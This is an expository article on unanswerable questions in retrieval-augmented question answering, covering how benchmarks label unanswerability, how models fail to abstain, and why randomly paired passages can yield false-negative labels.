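# Unanswerable questions in open-domain question answering, and answers invented from irrelevant passages

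## What it means for a passage not to answer a question

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering a question from a large collection of text, such as Wikipedia or a company's manuals, when the person asking supplies no passage. In most systems, a retriever returns the few passages that best match the question, and a language model then writes an answer from them. Engineers now usually call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It lets them update the collection without retraining the model, and it lets users check the answer against the passages. Both advantages depend on the passages containing the answer. When they don't, the system should tell the user so, but it may produce an answer anyway.

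### Retrieving, then answering

The two-step design took its modern form in DrQA, a system that Chen, Fisch and colleagues described in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017). DrQA searched just over five million Wikipedia articles. Its retriever used no machine learning. It reduced the question and every article to counts of words and word pairs, gave more weight to rare ones, and returned the five articles whose counts were closest to the question's. A neural network then scored every short stretch of words in those articles' paragraphs as a possible answer and output the highest-scoring one. Newer systems have better components, and a general-purpose language model now usually writes the answer instead of copying it from the text, but they still use the two steps described in the survey *Retrieving and Reading* (2021), in which a retriever finds documents and a "reader"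 infers the answer from them.

DrQA always returns an answer. It retrieves the five articles that best match the question, even if no article in the collection answers it, and then returns the highest-scoring span of text. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva, 2024) makes the general point that a retriever returns its top few passages for every question, so the model always receives text and has to learn from examples to recognize when that text doesn't help.

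In Chen and colleagues' tests on four sets of questions, the five retrieved articles contained the answer for 70% to 86% of the questions. For the rest, the neural network was choosing among passages that did not include the answer. Retrievers have improved since, but they still miss some passages, and they cannot find a passage that the collection lacks. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested current systems on a wiki about the video game Minecraft, and the retriever put the right passage among its five results for 91% of the questions that the wiki could answer.

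### One question, four passages

*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" as an illustration. Suppose a model receives this question with a single passage and an instruction to answer from that passage alone. Such instructions are common. The one in *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) restricts the model to what the passages contain and adds: "If the passages do not contain the answer, say that they do not." A grounded model is one that has been given such an instruction or trained to behave the same way. It abstains when it tells the user that the passage does not answer the question.

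Here are four passages the model might get, with the right response to each:

- A sentence from a biography giving Lincoln's birth date as February 12, 1809. The model should answer "February 12, 1809."
- A sentence about the Hindu sage Valmiki and his epic on the life of Rama. The model should abstain.
- A sentence giving August 1, 1843 as the birth date of Robert Todd Lincoln, the president's eldest son. The model should abstain.
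- A sentence giving Lincoln's birth date, wrongly, as February 12, 1819. The model should answer "February 12, 1819."

In the last of these, the response is false, but it counts as correct because the instruction was to report what the passage supports, and the passage supports 1819. Researchers score models this way. In *DisentQA*, Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) took a passage listing the countries that border Ukraine, among them Belarus and Romania, and replaced "Ukraine" with "Brazil" throughout. The correct answer to the question of which country borders both Belarus and Romania was then "Brazil." When they paired the same question with the sentence about Valmiki, the correct response was "unanswerable."

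The passage about Robert and the passage with the wrong date can both leave a user with a wrong birth date, but the error arises at different points. Everything in the passage about Robert is true. It shares the words "Abraham Lincoln" and "born" with the question and has a date where an answer would go, so a model that relies on matching words and the expected type of answer will reply "August 1, 1843." The model introduces this error, and anyone can find it by comparing the answer with the passage. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) reports a real case of the same kind from a strong model of the time. Given the question "who sang the song angel of my life" and a page about a different song, "My Life," the model answered "Billy Joel" with high confidence.

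When the passage gives the wrong date, a model that repeats it has followed its instruction, and the error is in the collection. Comparing the answer with the passage won't reveal that error; finding it would take a second source, or a model allowed to use what it learned in training. So a model that gets better at abstaining will do better on the passage about Robert, but its answer to the passage with the wrong date should not change.

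It helps to distinguish distracting passages from misleading ones. A distracting passage is related to the question but does not answer it, and may still lead the model to give an answer. Amiraz and colleagues measure this effect by the probability that the model fails to abstain. A misleading passage states or implies a wrong answer.

### Unanswerable relative to a passage

The same Lincoln question was answerable with two of the four passages and unanswerable with the other two. In research on question answering, "unanswerable" nearly always means that a given text does not supply an answer, though one may well exist elsewhere. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) made this meaning explicit in *Know What You Don't Know*, where they asked paid workers to write questions that were impossible to answer "based on the paragraph alone."

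A question that one page does not answer may be easy to answer from another source. One question Asai and Choi studied was a Google query asking when the second season of the television series *This Is Us* came out on DVD. Annotators had marked it unanswerable because the Wikipedia page they were given did not include the date. Asai and Choi found the date, September 11, 2018, elsewhere.

A text can answer a question even if nobody has marked it as doing so. Benchmark builders usually designate a gold passage, which annotators have marked as containing the answer, but a question can still be answerable when the retriever misses that passage. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) gives the example of a question about why glucose meters detect glucose and no other sugar. The retriever missed the gold document but returned another explaining that the meters rely on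 glucose oxidase, an enzyme that is very specific to one form of glucose. If the question were labeled unanswerable because the gold document was missing, a model's abstention would be scored as correct, even though the retrieved text contained the answer. Answerability depends on the content of the retrieved text, and researchers now define "sufficient context" by the same criterion.

Some questions cannot be answered whichever passage is supplied. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) has a class for questions that have no documented, commonly agreed answer and that further details would not make answerable. It separates these from questions that leave out something essential. If a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and the owner asks how much to give, the answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has to supply. The borders between such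 categories are somewhat fuzzy. Asai and Choi report a Bengali question about the father of the scientist Abdus Sattar Khan, for which their annotator could find no supporting document. The question has an answer, since Khan had a father, but a system that works from text has almost no chance of finding it.

Questions with a false premise need a different response. One example is the title of a paper by Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* No linguist invented it, so no passage can name the linguist, but abstaining would be a poor reply if the passage shows who did. *CREPE* (2022) argues that such questions can be answered by pointing out the false premise and correcting it. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) read 100 questions from real conversations with chatbots and judged that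 about 13% rested on a false premise.

A system that can search only a fixed collection may be unable to tell a question with a false premise from one whose answer is missing from the collection. Thakur and colleagues asked models how many armor points copper horse armor provides in Minecraft. The item is real and provides 4 points, but the wiki had no page on it until July 2025, and the retriever could search only a snapshot from that March. The retrieved pages covered leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. One model, Gemma 4 31B, replied that the text did not contain the answer and that it could not tell whether the item existed. Another, Qwen3 32B, replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide 0 points. The second reply took the item's absence from an old snapshot as evidence that it did not exist. The retrieved pages would not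 have justified that claim even if it had been true.

### True, supported, and right to answer

When someone calls a model's answer "correct," they may be making any of three judgements.

Judging whether an answer is true requires comparing it with the world, while judging whether the passage supports it requires comparing it with the passage. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose a simple test for support in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. The answer is written as a full sentence after the words "According to the passage", and it passes if an ordinary reader would affirm the result. They deliberately leave out whether the passage is accurate. The third judgement is whether the model was right to answer at all rather than abstain. For a grounded model, that depends on the question and the passage, not on the answer it gave.

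The Lincoln passages show how the three come apart:

| Passage | Model's answer | True? | Supported? | Right to answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln's correct date | February 12, 1809 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lincoln's correct date | February 12, 1812 (a misreading) | No | No | Yes |
| Valmiki's epic | February 12, 1809 | Yes | No | No |
| Robert's birth date | August 1, 1843 | No | No | No |
| A wrong date for Lincoln | February 12, 1819 | No | Yes | Yes |
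| A wrong date for Lincoln | February 12, 1809 | Yes | No | Yes |

A passage can support an answer without stating it word for word, though it isn't always clear whether it does. In Rashkin and colleagues' example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, which together support the claim that he was 25 when it came out. They are less sure about a passage that gives the running times of three films, and a model that adds them up to report the total length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is right, but the reader has to know already that those three films make up the trilogy. If a passage says that Lincoln died on April 15, 1865, at the age of 56, the reader can work out that he was born between April 1808 and April 1809, but not the exact day. Kochergin and Konovalov allowed for such cases by adding a "partial" label between yes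 and no.

In the table, the true answer given for the passage about Valmiki deserves the most attention because it is easy to mistake for success. The date cannot have come from the passage, so it came from the model's parametric knowledge, the facts stored in its weights during training. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) calls this failure "correct but unsupported" and illustrates it with a model that names Shakespeare as the author of *Romeo and Juliet* when the retrieved document mentions only *Hamlet*. The answer is correct, but the user cannot verify it from the document, and a model that answers this way will do so just as readily when its parametric knowledge is wrong.

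A test that checks only whether answers are true will miss correct answers that the passages don't support. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the gold passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets and counted correct answers separately from both refusals and false answers. It calls a correct answer after the removal a "gold leak." The origin of such an answer is still uncertain, since another passage left in the collection might have contained it.

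Answers in widely used products can also be true without being fully supported by their sources. Google's AI Overviews are generated answers that appear with search results and link to web pages. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the AI startup Oumi checked whether the linked pages supported the answers in 4,326 searches. With the Gemini 2 model, 37% of the correct answers lacked full support from those pages. With its successor, Gemini 3, the figure rose to 56%, although accuracy also improved. The Decoder reports that Google said the study has "serious holes." The standard was strict, since a single unsupported detail was enough for a correct answer to fail. An answer that failed also didn't necessarily come from the model's memory, because the model may have used pages that the answer did not cite.

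Whether a model should answer from memory depends on what it is supposed to do. Thakur and colleagues let models use both the retrieved passages and their memory, and count abstaining as correct only when neither supports an answer. By that rule, a model that is given a passage about Valmiki and replies "February 12, 1809" from memory has answered correctly. Aharoni and colleagues instead train a model to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. If the passage had the wrong date for Lincoln, such a model could report 1819 from the passage and 1809 from memory, and the user would at least know that something needed checking.

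## How benchmarks label questions as unanswerable

Building a benchmark requires deciding, for thousands of question-passage pairs, whether the passage answers the question. Some builders collect real queries and ask annotators which ones a given page does not answer. Others pay people to write questions that a paragraph cannot answer, or remove the answer from the text. These methods produce different labeling mistakes, and a model can sometimes guess the label without reading the passage.

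### Real queries and the pages paired with them

Natural Questions, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues at Google published in 2019, consists of anonymized queries that people typed into Google Search. Each query comes with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results. As Asai and Choi describe the procedure, an annotator first looks for a single paragraph, called the long answer, that has enough information to answer the query. If there is one, the annotator looks inside it for a short answer of one or more brief stretches of text. If no single paragraph is enough, the annotator marks the question unanswerable, even if the page contains the answer spread over two paragraphs.

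Of the training questions, 35.2% have a short answer, 14.7% have only a long one and 50.1% are unanswerable. Counting every question without a short answer as unanswerable would raise that last share to 64.8%, because it would wrongly include the 14.7% whose answer is on the page but takes a paragraph to state.

Missing evidence explains only part of the 50.1%. Annotators rejected about 14% of all queries as bad questions. *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (Gautam, Zhang and Klakow, 2023) gives 37% as the share of queries that the Wikipedia page does not answer, which accounts for the rest.

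Five annotators judge each question used in evaluation, and the question counts as answerable if at least two of them find an answer, even if the other three find none. If one annotator's failure to find an answer were enough to make abstaining correct, a model could score well by abstaining every time. Asai and Choi found that pairs of annotators agreed on whether a question was answerable 78.9% of the time.

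Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *TyDi QA*, followed a similar plan in eleven languages but had no search logs to draw on. They showed people the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked them to write a question that they wanted answered and that the snippet did not answer. The question could be only loosely related to the snippet, so someone who read "Apple is a fruit" might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. They then ran each question through Google, restricted to Wikipedia in that language, and used the top result as the page where annotators looked for an answer. One annotator judged each training question. Three judged each evaluation question, which counted as answerable only if at least two of them found an answer.

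The results depended heavily on the language. Annotators found a passage that answered the question for 76% of the Arabic questions and 24% of the Kiswahili ones. Clark and colleagues attribute such differences to how much Wikipedia contains in each language. Kiswahili questions are no harder to answer in principle, but Kiswahili Wikipedia has less text to answer them from.

Clark and colleagues also had expert linguists check the labels on a sample of 200 Finnish and Russian questions. When an annotator had marked "no answer," the experts agreed 85% of the time. In every error, the article contained an answer that the annotator had missed. Some of these articles were under 1,000 words, so length alone doesn't explain the errors. Clark and colleagues expected that using three annotators would remove most of these errors from the evaluation questions, but the training questions lack that safeguard.

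### Why annotators found no answer

Asai and Choi examined what the label "unanswerable" covered in practice, using 450 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions and 350 in Bengali, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Telugu from TyDi QA. They used only questions on which the original annotators had agreed unanimously. They and five native speakers then searched the web for an answer to each question and assigned a cause for the label. The TyDi QA column below pools the five languages.

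| Cause | Example | Natural Questions | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question whose answer is not in the text provided | How many stamps did the USSR produce in 1938? | 25% | 61% |
| Answer needs a longer explanation | How does a Bernese mountain dog differ from a Swiss mountain dog? | 20% | 7% |
| Answer combines several paragraphs or pages | How many Indian states have an international border? | 6% | 15% |
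| Ill-formed or vague question | "the judds love can build a bridge album" | 38% | 8% |
| False premise | Which Harry Potter film came out in 2008? | 3% | 2% |
| Annotators missed an answer on the page | Who played Will Smith's girlfriend in *Independence Day*? | 8% | 7% |

The largest group of unanswerable examples in Natural Questions is queries that are barely questions, while in TyDi QA it is sensible factual questions paired with the wrong page. One Japanese question in TyDi QA was how old Vincent Thomas Lombardi, the American football coach, was when he died. Google returned the page of a Japanese voice actor who had played a character called Vincent, although Japanese Wikipedia has an article on Lombardi that gives the answer, 57.

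Asai and Choi recorded where they found answers to the factual questions. For Natural Questions, the answer was outside Wikipedia about three quarters of the time. Of the 200 factual questions from TyDi QA that they found answers to, 110 had answers on a different Wikipedia page, and 46 had answers in a table or information box on the same page that the annotators had judged. Clark and colleagues had removed tables, long lists and information boxes to keep the task to running text, so the annotators never saw them. These 46 questions are unanswerable from the text provided, but a reader of the original web page could have answered them.

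The "unanswerable" labels are hard to reuse today for questions that need an explanation or facts from several places. Asai and Choi attribute these labels to the design of the task, which requires the answer to come from a single paragraph. A current language model can read several passages and write an answer in its own words. If it answered one of these questions correctly, a benchmark that relied on the old label would count the answer as a failure to abstain.

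The last row is smaller but more awkward, because every annotator had agreed on these questions, so voting did not catch the error. The error rate ranged from 1% in Korean to 18% in Bengali, although the Bengali figure comes from only 50 questions. Assigning a cause is also a matter of judgement. For Natural Questions, the annotators agreed on only about 70% of questions before they discussed the difficult cases, and on over 90% afterwards.

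### How the open-domain versions lost these questions

The version of Natural Questions that became a standard test for open-domain question answering has no unanswerable questions. It comes from *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019), which describes a system that searches all of English Wikipedia, split into more than 13 million blocks. Lee, Chang and Toutanova kept only the questions with a short answer and discarded the page that came with each. They also dropped answers longer than five tokens (words or pieces of words), because long answers tended to look like excerpts from a page. That left 79,168 questions for training, 8,757 for development and 3,610 for testing.

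It makes sense to drop the unanswerable questions because the label meant only that one particular page did not answer the question, so it has no meaning once that page is removed. The answer might be elsewhere in Wikipedia, as it was for about a fifth of the factual questions that Asai and Choi examined in Natural Questions. Lee and colleagues' scoring method also could not handle these questions. It gave a system credit if its answer matched a reference answer, ignoring small differences such as capital letters, and unanswerable questions have no reference answer.

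The drawback is that every question in the open version has an answer, so a system that never abstains is not penalized. Other builders made similar cuts. Clark and colleagues released a simplified TyDi QA that supplies only the gold passage and omits the unanswerable questions, partly so that researchers could run it with existing software. Rajpurkar and colleagues mention that the trivia dataset TriviaQA's builders left out documents from their search results that lacked the answer. They also mention that NewsQA, a set of questions on news articles, leaves out the 9.5% of questions that its builders found unanswerable. Researchers who wanted to train or test an open-domain system on unanswerable cases then had to make new ones, for instance by pairing questions with random passages.

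### Questions written to have no answer

The original SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, gave a model a question and a Wikipedia paragraph that always contained the answer. A model could do well by choosing the text that seemed most related to the question, without checking that it was an answer. In 2018, Rajpurkar and colleagues introduced SQuAD 2.0, which keeps the old questions and adds 53,775 that their paragraphs do not answer.

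The new questions had to be relevant to the paragraph, since otherwise a model could spot them by counting the words they shared with it. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question asks for, or a model could abstain whenever it found nothing of that type. For example, if a question asks which company someone founded in 1992, some company should appear in the paragraph.

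For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues showed each paid worker a whole article and asked for up to five questions per paragraph that mentioned things in the paragraph but could not be answered from it. Workers also saw existing SQuAD questions, so that theirs would look similar. For example, one paragraph about American conservation law mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty on whaling, but doesn't name the treaty. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" and the plausible wrong answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act." The researchers discarded the questions of anyone who wrote 25 or fewer on an article, because they thought people who gave up early had often misunderstood the task.

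They then read 100 of the development set questions labelled unanswerable. In 21, the writer had swapped one name, number or date for another. For example, a paragraph gives a sea-level projection from a third report, and the question asks about the fourth. In another 20 the writer had used an antonym of a word in the paragraph, and in 9 the writer had added or removed a negation. Some were subtler, as when a paragraph gives a 2011 conclusion about which bacterium caused the Black Death and the question asks who discovered the bacterium. Seven of the 100 were answerable.

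The true error rate may be higher than 7%. Gautam and colleagues had three people judge another 100 of the workers' questions, which scored 0.83 on a scale where 1 means that all are unanswerable. That implies an error rate of about 17%. Both samples are small and the judges sometimes disagreed, so a reasonable guess is between 7% and 17%.

Rajpurkar and colleagues tested whether they needed paid workers to write unanswerable questions by comparing the workers' questions with two cheaper sources. One paired an existing question with another paragraph from the same article that shared words with it. The other edited an existing question by rule, replacing names and numbers with similar ones and some words with their opposites. They trained and tested the same three models on each kind of data and scored them by F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the reference answer. On an unanswerable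 question, a model gets full credit for abstaining and none for anything else. The best model scored lowest on the workers' questions in SQuAD 2.0, with 67.6, compared with 83.0 on the swapped paragraphs and 89.6 on the rule-edited questions. On the SQuAD 2.0 test set, the best model scored 66.3, people scored 89.5, and a program that always abstained scored 48.9.

When models answered a question they should have declined, about half of their answers exactly matched the wrong answers that the workers had marked as plausible. The same was true of people.

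Automatic editing also mislabels some questions. Gautam and colleagues' method, which swaps names and opposites much as the rules above do, scored 0.78 for unanswerability, close to the paid workers' score. But a swap can leave a question answerable. For example, one passage says that Chopin's father married Justyna Krzyżanowska, and it still answers the question when "Chopin's father married who?" becomes "Chopin's mother married who?" A trained question generator that they tested for comparison did much worse, with 44% of its supposedly unanswerable questions having an answer in the text. Another generator scored 0.91, largely because it produced unreadable or off-topic questions.

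### Are the written questions too artificial?

Unlike people who type a query, the workers who wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions knew what the passage contained, and they were trying to fool a machine. Kwiatkowski and colleagues argued that a model can recognize these questions with little reasoning. In a 2019 comparison of question-answering datasets, Mark Yatskar found that the questions mostly imitate a confused questioner, who brings in a made-up entity, contradicts a stated fact or gets the topic wrong.

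Asai and Choi tested how easy the label is to predict. They trained one classifier that saw only the question, and compared it with strong question-answering models that also saw the text:

| | Most common label | Question only | Question and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0% | 63.0% | 94.1% |
| TyDi QA | 58.2% | 70.2% | 79.4% |
| Natural Questions | 58.9% | 72.7% | 82.5% |

The SQuAD 2.0 result partly supports the objection. A model that had read the paragraph correctly judged whether the question was answerable 94% of the time. Only three years earlier, the best system's score had been closer to the score for always abstaining than to human performance. But the wording of the questions revealed less about whether they were answerable than one might expect from artificial data. Asai and Choi suggest that the workers succeeded in making the unanswerable questions look answerable.

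Natural queries also contain clues that they are unanswerable. Asai and Choi looked at 50 Natural Questions examples that both the question-only classifier and the full model had classified correctly. About a third were obviously too vague or not proper questions. Others asked for a list, such as the top ten air defense systems in the world, which a single paragraph rarely provides. Some contained telltale phrases, as in "which of the following would result in an snp?", with the options missing. A model can learn to abstain on all of these without learning to judge whether a passage supports an answer.

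The lower scores on natural queries may also reflect longer inputs and noisier labels, so they don't by themselves show that the reasoning is harder. A SQuAD 2.0 model reads one paragraph, while a page in Natural Questions has 131 on average. Asai and Choi found that individual annotators matched the majority verdict on Natural Questions only 85.6% of the time, so a model at 82.5% had little room to improve. The full model was marked wrong on nearly half of the questions where annotators had missed an answer, even though it had found the right answer in some of those cases.

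Error rates broken down by why a question is unanswerable are more useful than the overall score. On Natural Questions, the full model misjudged the answerability of 7% of the ill-formed questions but 24% of the factual questions whose answer was elsewhere. The second group is much closer to what a model faces when a retriever misses the right passage. Many natural negatives lack the well-formed questions and on-topic paragraphs found in SQuAD 2.0. SQuAD 2.0 does not reflect how people ask questions, but that does not make the natural data a better test of whether a model checks its evidence.

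### Taking the evidence away

A benchmark builder can also start with a question with a known answer and remove the text that supplies the answer. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) did this for questions that take two to four steps to answer, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The reader has to find out that the first president was Sam Nujoma, and then that Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him. Nujoma is the bridge entity, the name that links the two steps.

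To make a question unanswerable, Trivedi and colleagues remove paragraphs that contain the bridge entity. Earlier work removed only the paragraphs that annotators had marked as supporting the answer, which could leave an unmarked paragraph with the same fact. Searching for the entity's name also finds those unmarked paragraphs, but it can still miss one that supports the answer without using the name, such as a paragraph that calls Pohamba Namibia's second president and doesn't mention Nujoma.

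The full dataset has about 50,000 questions in contrasting pairs, one answerable and one not. Because the same question appears once with its evidence and once without, its wording cannot reveal whether it is answerable, as it can in Natural Questions.

Kirichenko and colleagues used a cruder form of deletion for AbstentionBench in 2025. They copied mathematics and science problems that give some information before the final question, then deleted everything before the question from the copies. A model might then be asked for a total without being given any of the quantities. The "unanswerable" label is very likely to be right, because the missing information was specific to the problem and no encyclopedia would contain it. But these problems test whether a model notices that a question is incomplete, which is easier than noticing that a passage on the right topic lacks the needed fact.

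When a question is about the real world, the model may have learned the answer in training and still say "Pohamba" after the paragraph is deleted. Several recent benchmarks therefore withhold facts too new for the model to have learned.

Thakur and colleagues labeled questions as unanswerable based on when wiki pages were created. Their March 2025 snapshot of the Minecraft wiki has 2,642 pages, and they gathered another 170 that editors created later. A language model used the old pages to write a short scenario about a player, then picked a fact from a related new page and wrote a question with that fact as the answer. Because a new page may repeat something an old page already covers, a different model searched the old pages and rejected the question if they stated the fact or answered the question.

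Thakur and colleagues also read all the surviving unanswerable questions against the old pages. They dropped 21 malformed ones, including some about items the game has never had, and found none that the old pages answered. The final set has 300 unanswerable and 700 answerable questions. They also removed questions with words such as "new" or "recently," and chose the one of three candidate models whose answerable and unanswerable questions were hardest to tell apart by their wording.

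Some cases are borderline, such as a player asking whether the new copper tools accept an enchantment that iron tools accept. A guess based on iron tools could easily be right, but Thakur and colleagues want the model to abstain rather than guess. They also asked each model the unanswerable questions without any retrieved text, to check whether it had seen the new pages during training.

*Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (2025) creates unanswerable questions by basing them at least partly on articles outside the document collection. Its procedure extracts topics from the collection, finds recent related articles on Google News, PubMed and several preprint servers, and uses them to generate questions. A fully unanswerable question draws only on the outside articles, while a partially unanswerable one also uses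 at least one document from the collection. According to Thakur and colleagues, another 2025 benchmark, UAEval4RAG, also takes some of its questions from news newer than its database.

### What recent benchmarks use

Withholding evidence is the newest of these procedures, but benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 still use the older ones. For example, the 20 datasets in AbstentionBench (2025) include MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0, which uses questions that paid workers wrote in 2018.

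*PeerQA* (Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych, 2025) uses better-informed annotators to label questions after they have been asked. Its questions came from scientists reviewing research papers. A language model rewrote them to make sense on their own, and they were then sent to the papers' authors, who marked 112 of the 579 as unanswerable from the published paper. This could happen when they had answered a reviewer in their reply but never added the answer to the paper. An author is much less likely than a hired annotator to overlook something in the text, but the method only works where such people exist and are willing to respond.

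Researchers also still edit answerable questions to make them unanswerable, now with more checking. *CoverSynth* (2026) makes a single controlled edit to a question already checked to be answerable. It keeps the result only if a check against the collection confirms the intended problem: missing evidence, a false premise, a missing detail or an ambiguity. This check should catch cases like the one about Chopin's mother. Thakur and colleagues describe RefusalBench as altering existing pairs of questions and passages.

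Some recent tests are easier than SQuAD 2.0 was meant to be. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) simulates a failed search by giving the model five documents irrelevant to the question. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), a report by a team in the SemEval language-processing competitions, describes an extreme case, an evaluation set in which all 97 unanswerable questions came with no passage. A program that replied "I don't know" whenever the passage was empty would have handled them all correctly. The team recommends supplying distracting passages with these questions, as a real retriever would.

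## Why a passage paired at random may still contain an answer

The easiest way to make an unanswerable example is to replace a question's gold passage with one from another question. A program labels the pair "unanswerable." Researchers call such a pair a negative, or a random negative if the passage was picked at random. Nobody has to write a question or read a passage, so a dataset of answerable questions can yield as many negatives as needed.

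The "unanswerable" label is correct only if a passage chosen for one question doesn't also answer the question it is randomly paired with. That is usually true, but the program doesn't check it. If the passage does contain an answer, the pair is a false negative. False negatives in the training data teach the model to abstain when it should answer, and those in a test cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

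### The pairing recipe

Fu, Godbole and Jia (2023), in *SCENE*, used the recipe in its barest form. Models train on small groups of examples called batches, and their program handles one batch at a time:

1. Take the questions in the batch, each with its own passage.
2. Shuffle the questions and leave the passages where they are.
3. Discard any question that lands back in its original position, since that pair is already in the batch.
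4. Label every other pair unanswerable.

The third step compares positions, not text. If two questions in the batch are about the same paragraph and trade places, each still gets the paragraph that answers it, but the program labels both pairs unanswerable.

Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues likewise paired training questions with random passages for DisentQA, and said these passages were "not expected to include information useful to generate the original answer." That expectation is safe when a question about Ukraine's neighbors is paired with a passage about Valmiki.

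Older versions of this method paired questions with passages less randomly. In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017), Levy, Seo and colleagues wanted a model that could fill a database with facts from text. They paired a question about one fact with a sentence stating a different fact about the same person. For example, they paired "Who is Angela Merkel married to?" with a sentence saying that she was a German politician and chancellor. A sentence about the right person is more likely to contain the answer than a random one, so they required that the answer not appear in it. This gave them over 2 million negative examples.

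In *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading*, Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues (2018) swapped the question instead of the passage. Their passages were official rules, such as who has to pay British National Insurance while working abroad. For each rule, they drew a random question from the other documents in the dataset.

Retrievers also learn from random negatives. Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) describe the usual method in *RocketQA*. For each question in a batch of B questions, the negatives are the gold passages of the other B − 1 questions, so no extra text has to be loaded.

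### How an answer gets in

A randomly paired passage often comes from the same article as the question. The original SQuAD has 87,599 training questions on 442 articles, or about 198 per article, and several questions usually share a paragraph. Even when two questions about an article have their answers in different paragraphs, those paragraphs may overlap in content.

Collections also contain duplicate documents. Kochergin and Konovalov found near-verbatim copies of gold documents filed under other identifiers, so a program that excludes the gold document by its identifier will not exclude the copy. Splitting pages into overlapping chunks, as many systems do, creates more duplicates.

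Some facts also appear independently in many documents. Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, broke passages into single facts and measured the share that also appeared in a different passage. This share was 1.4% in a sample of Wikipedia passages, 25.1% in the US legal code, 49.7% in patents, and 63.2% in the annual reports of six technology companies, where disclosure rules lead to repeated language. The Wikipedia figure comes from only 3,218 passages, so it probably understates repetition across the whole encyclopedia.

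Finally, a question may have many right answers. Natural Questions includes the question "Who is the guy on Keeping Up with the Kardashians?" The gold passage is about Jonathan Cheban, but Scott Disick and Kanye West were also prominent on the show, and a passage about either man's role would be a fair answer. Questions that ask for an explanation are even more likely to be answered by another passage. For example, any decent account of yin and yang answers a question about what the name means.

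### Containing the words and supporting the answer

A passage can contain the answer's words without answering the question. Charles Darwin was born on the same day as Abraham Lincoln, so a biography of Darwin may well include "February 12, 1809," but it does not answer "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" A program that paired the two and labeled the question unanswerable from that passage would be right. A passage can also answer the question without containing that exact string, for example by giving Lincoln's birthday as "12 February 1809."

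Some real passages fall between these cases. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) examined 100 examples, half from SQuAD and half from Natural Questions, on which a method for predicting answerability disagreed with the benchmark's label. In 12, the answer was in the passage but had no clear connection to the question. In 26, the label looked wrong. Because the examples were chosen for this disagreement, the rates for the full datasets would be much lower.

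### The arithmetic

Suppose a pool has N passages and m of them answer a question. A single random draw gives a false negative with probability m/N. If the program draws k passages for that question, the chance that at least one of them answers it is about 1 − (1 − m/N)^k, which is close to km/N when that value is small. The formula treats the draws as independent, and drawing without repeats makes the true figure slightly higher.

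Nobody can know m, the number of passages that answer a question, without reading the whole pool, so a worked example has to assume a value. MS MARCO, a collection built around questions that people typed into Microsoft's Bing search engine, has 8,841,823 passages. Suppose that 100 of them answer a given question.

Suppose that every SQuAD article has 198 questions and every paragraph has five, and that each question's answer appears in its own paragraph and in one other paragraph of the same article. Of the other 197 questions in the article, nine would then have a passage that answers it: the four that share its paragraph and the five attached to the other one.

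For Cho and Lee's annual reports, suppose ten other passages repeat the fact. The last column is for a training batch of 32, in which the retriever uses the other 31 passages as negatives.

| Pool | Other passages (N) | Assumed to answer (m) | One draw is a false negative | At least one of 31 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of MS MARCO | 8,841,822 | 100 | 0.001% | 0.04% |
| All SQuAD training pairs | 87,598 | 9 | 0.01% | 0.3% |
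| Annual reports | 3,280 | 10 | 0.3% | 9% |
| A single SQuAD article | 197 | 9 | 4.6% | 77% |

With one random negative per training question, the two SQuAD rows give about nine false negatives in the whole training set if the program draws from every article, and about 4,000 if it draws only from the question's own article. Nine bad labels in 87,599 will do no harm, but 4,000 might, because they all train the model to abstain when the passage is on the right topic and contains the answer.

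The risk that a randomly drawn passage contains an answer depends on how the batch was put together, but not on the batch's size. If a data file lists its questions article by article and a program cuts it into batches without shuffling, most questions will be paired with passages from the same article, even if nobody intended that.

The annual reports show that even in a very repetitive collection, a single passage drawn at random can be fairly unlikely to contain the answer. Although 63.2% of the facts appear in at least one other passage, the risk in a single draw depends on m/N, the share of passages that state a particular fact. The risk becomes a problem when the program draws many passages per question, or when a handful of standard paragraphs recur in hundreds of places.

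### Safeguards and what they miss

Excluding the question's own document, as Saeidi and colleagues did, takes almost no effort and removes the risk that another passage in that document contains the answer. Under the assumptions above, it reduces m for SQuAD from nine to zero. It does not remove copies or repeated facts in other documents. It also discards the passages most likely to look relevant, so the remaining negatives are easier to spot.

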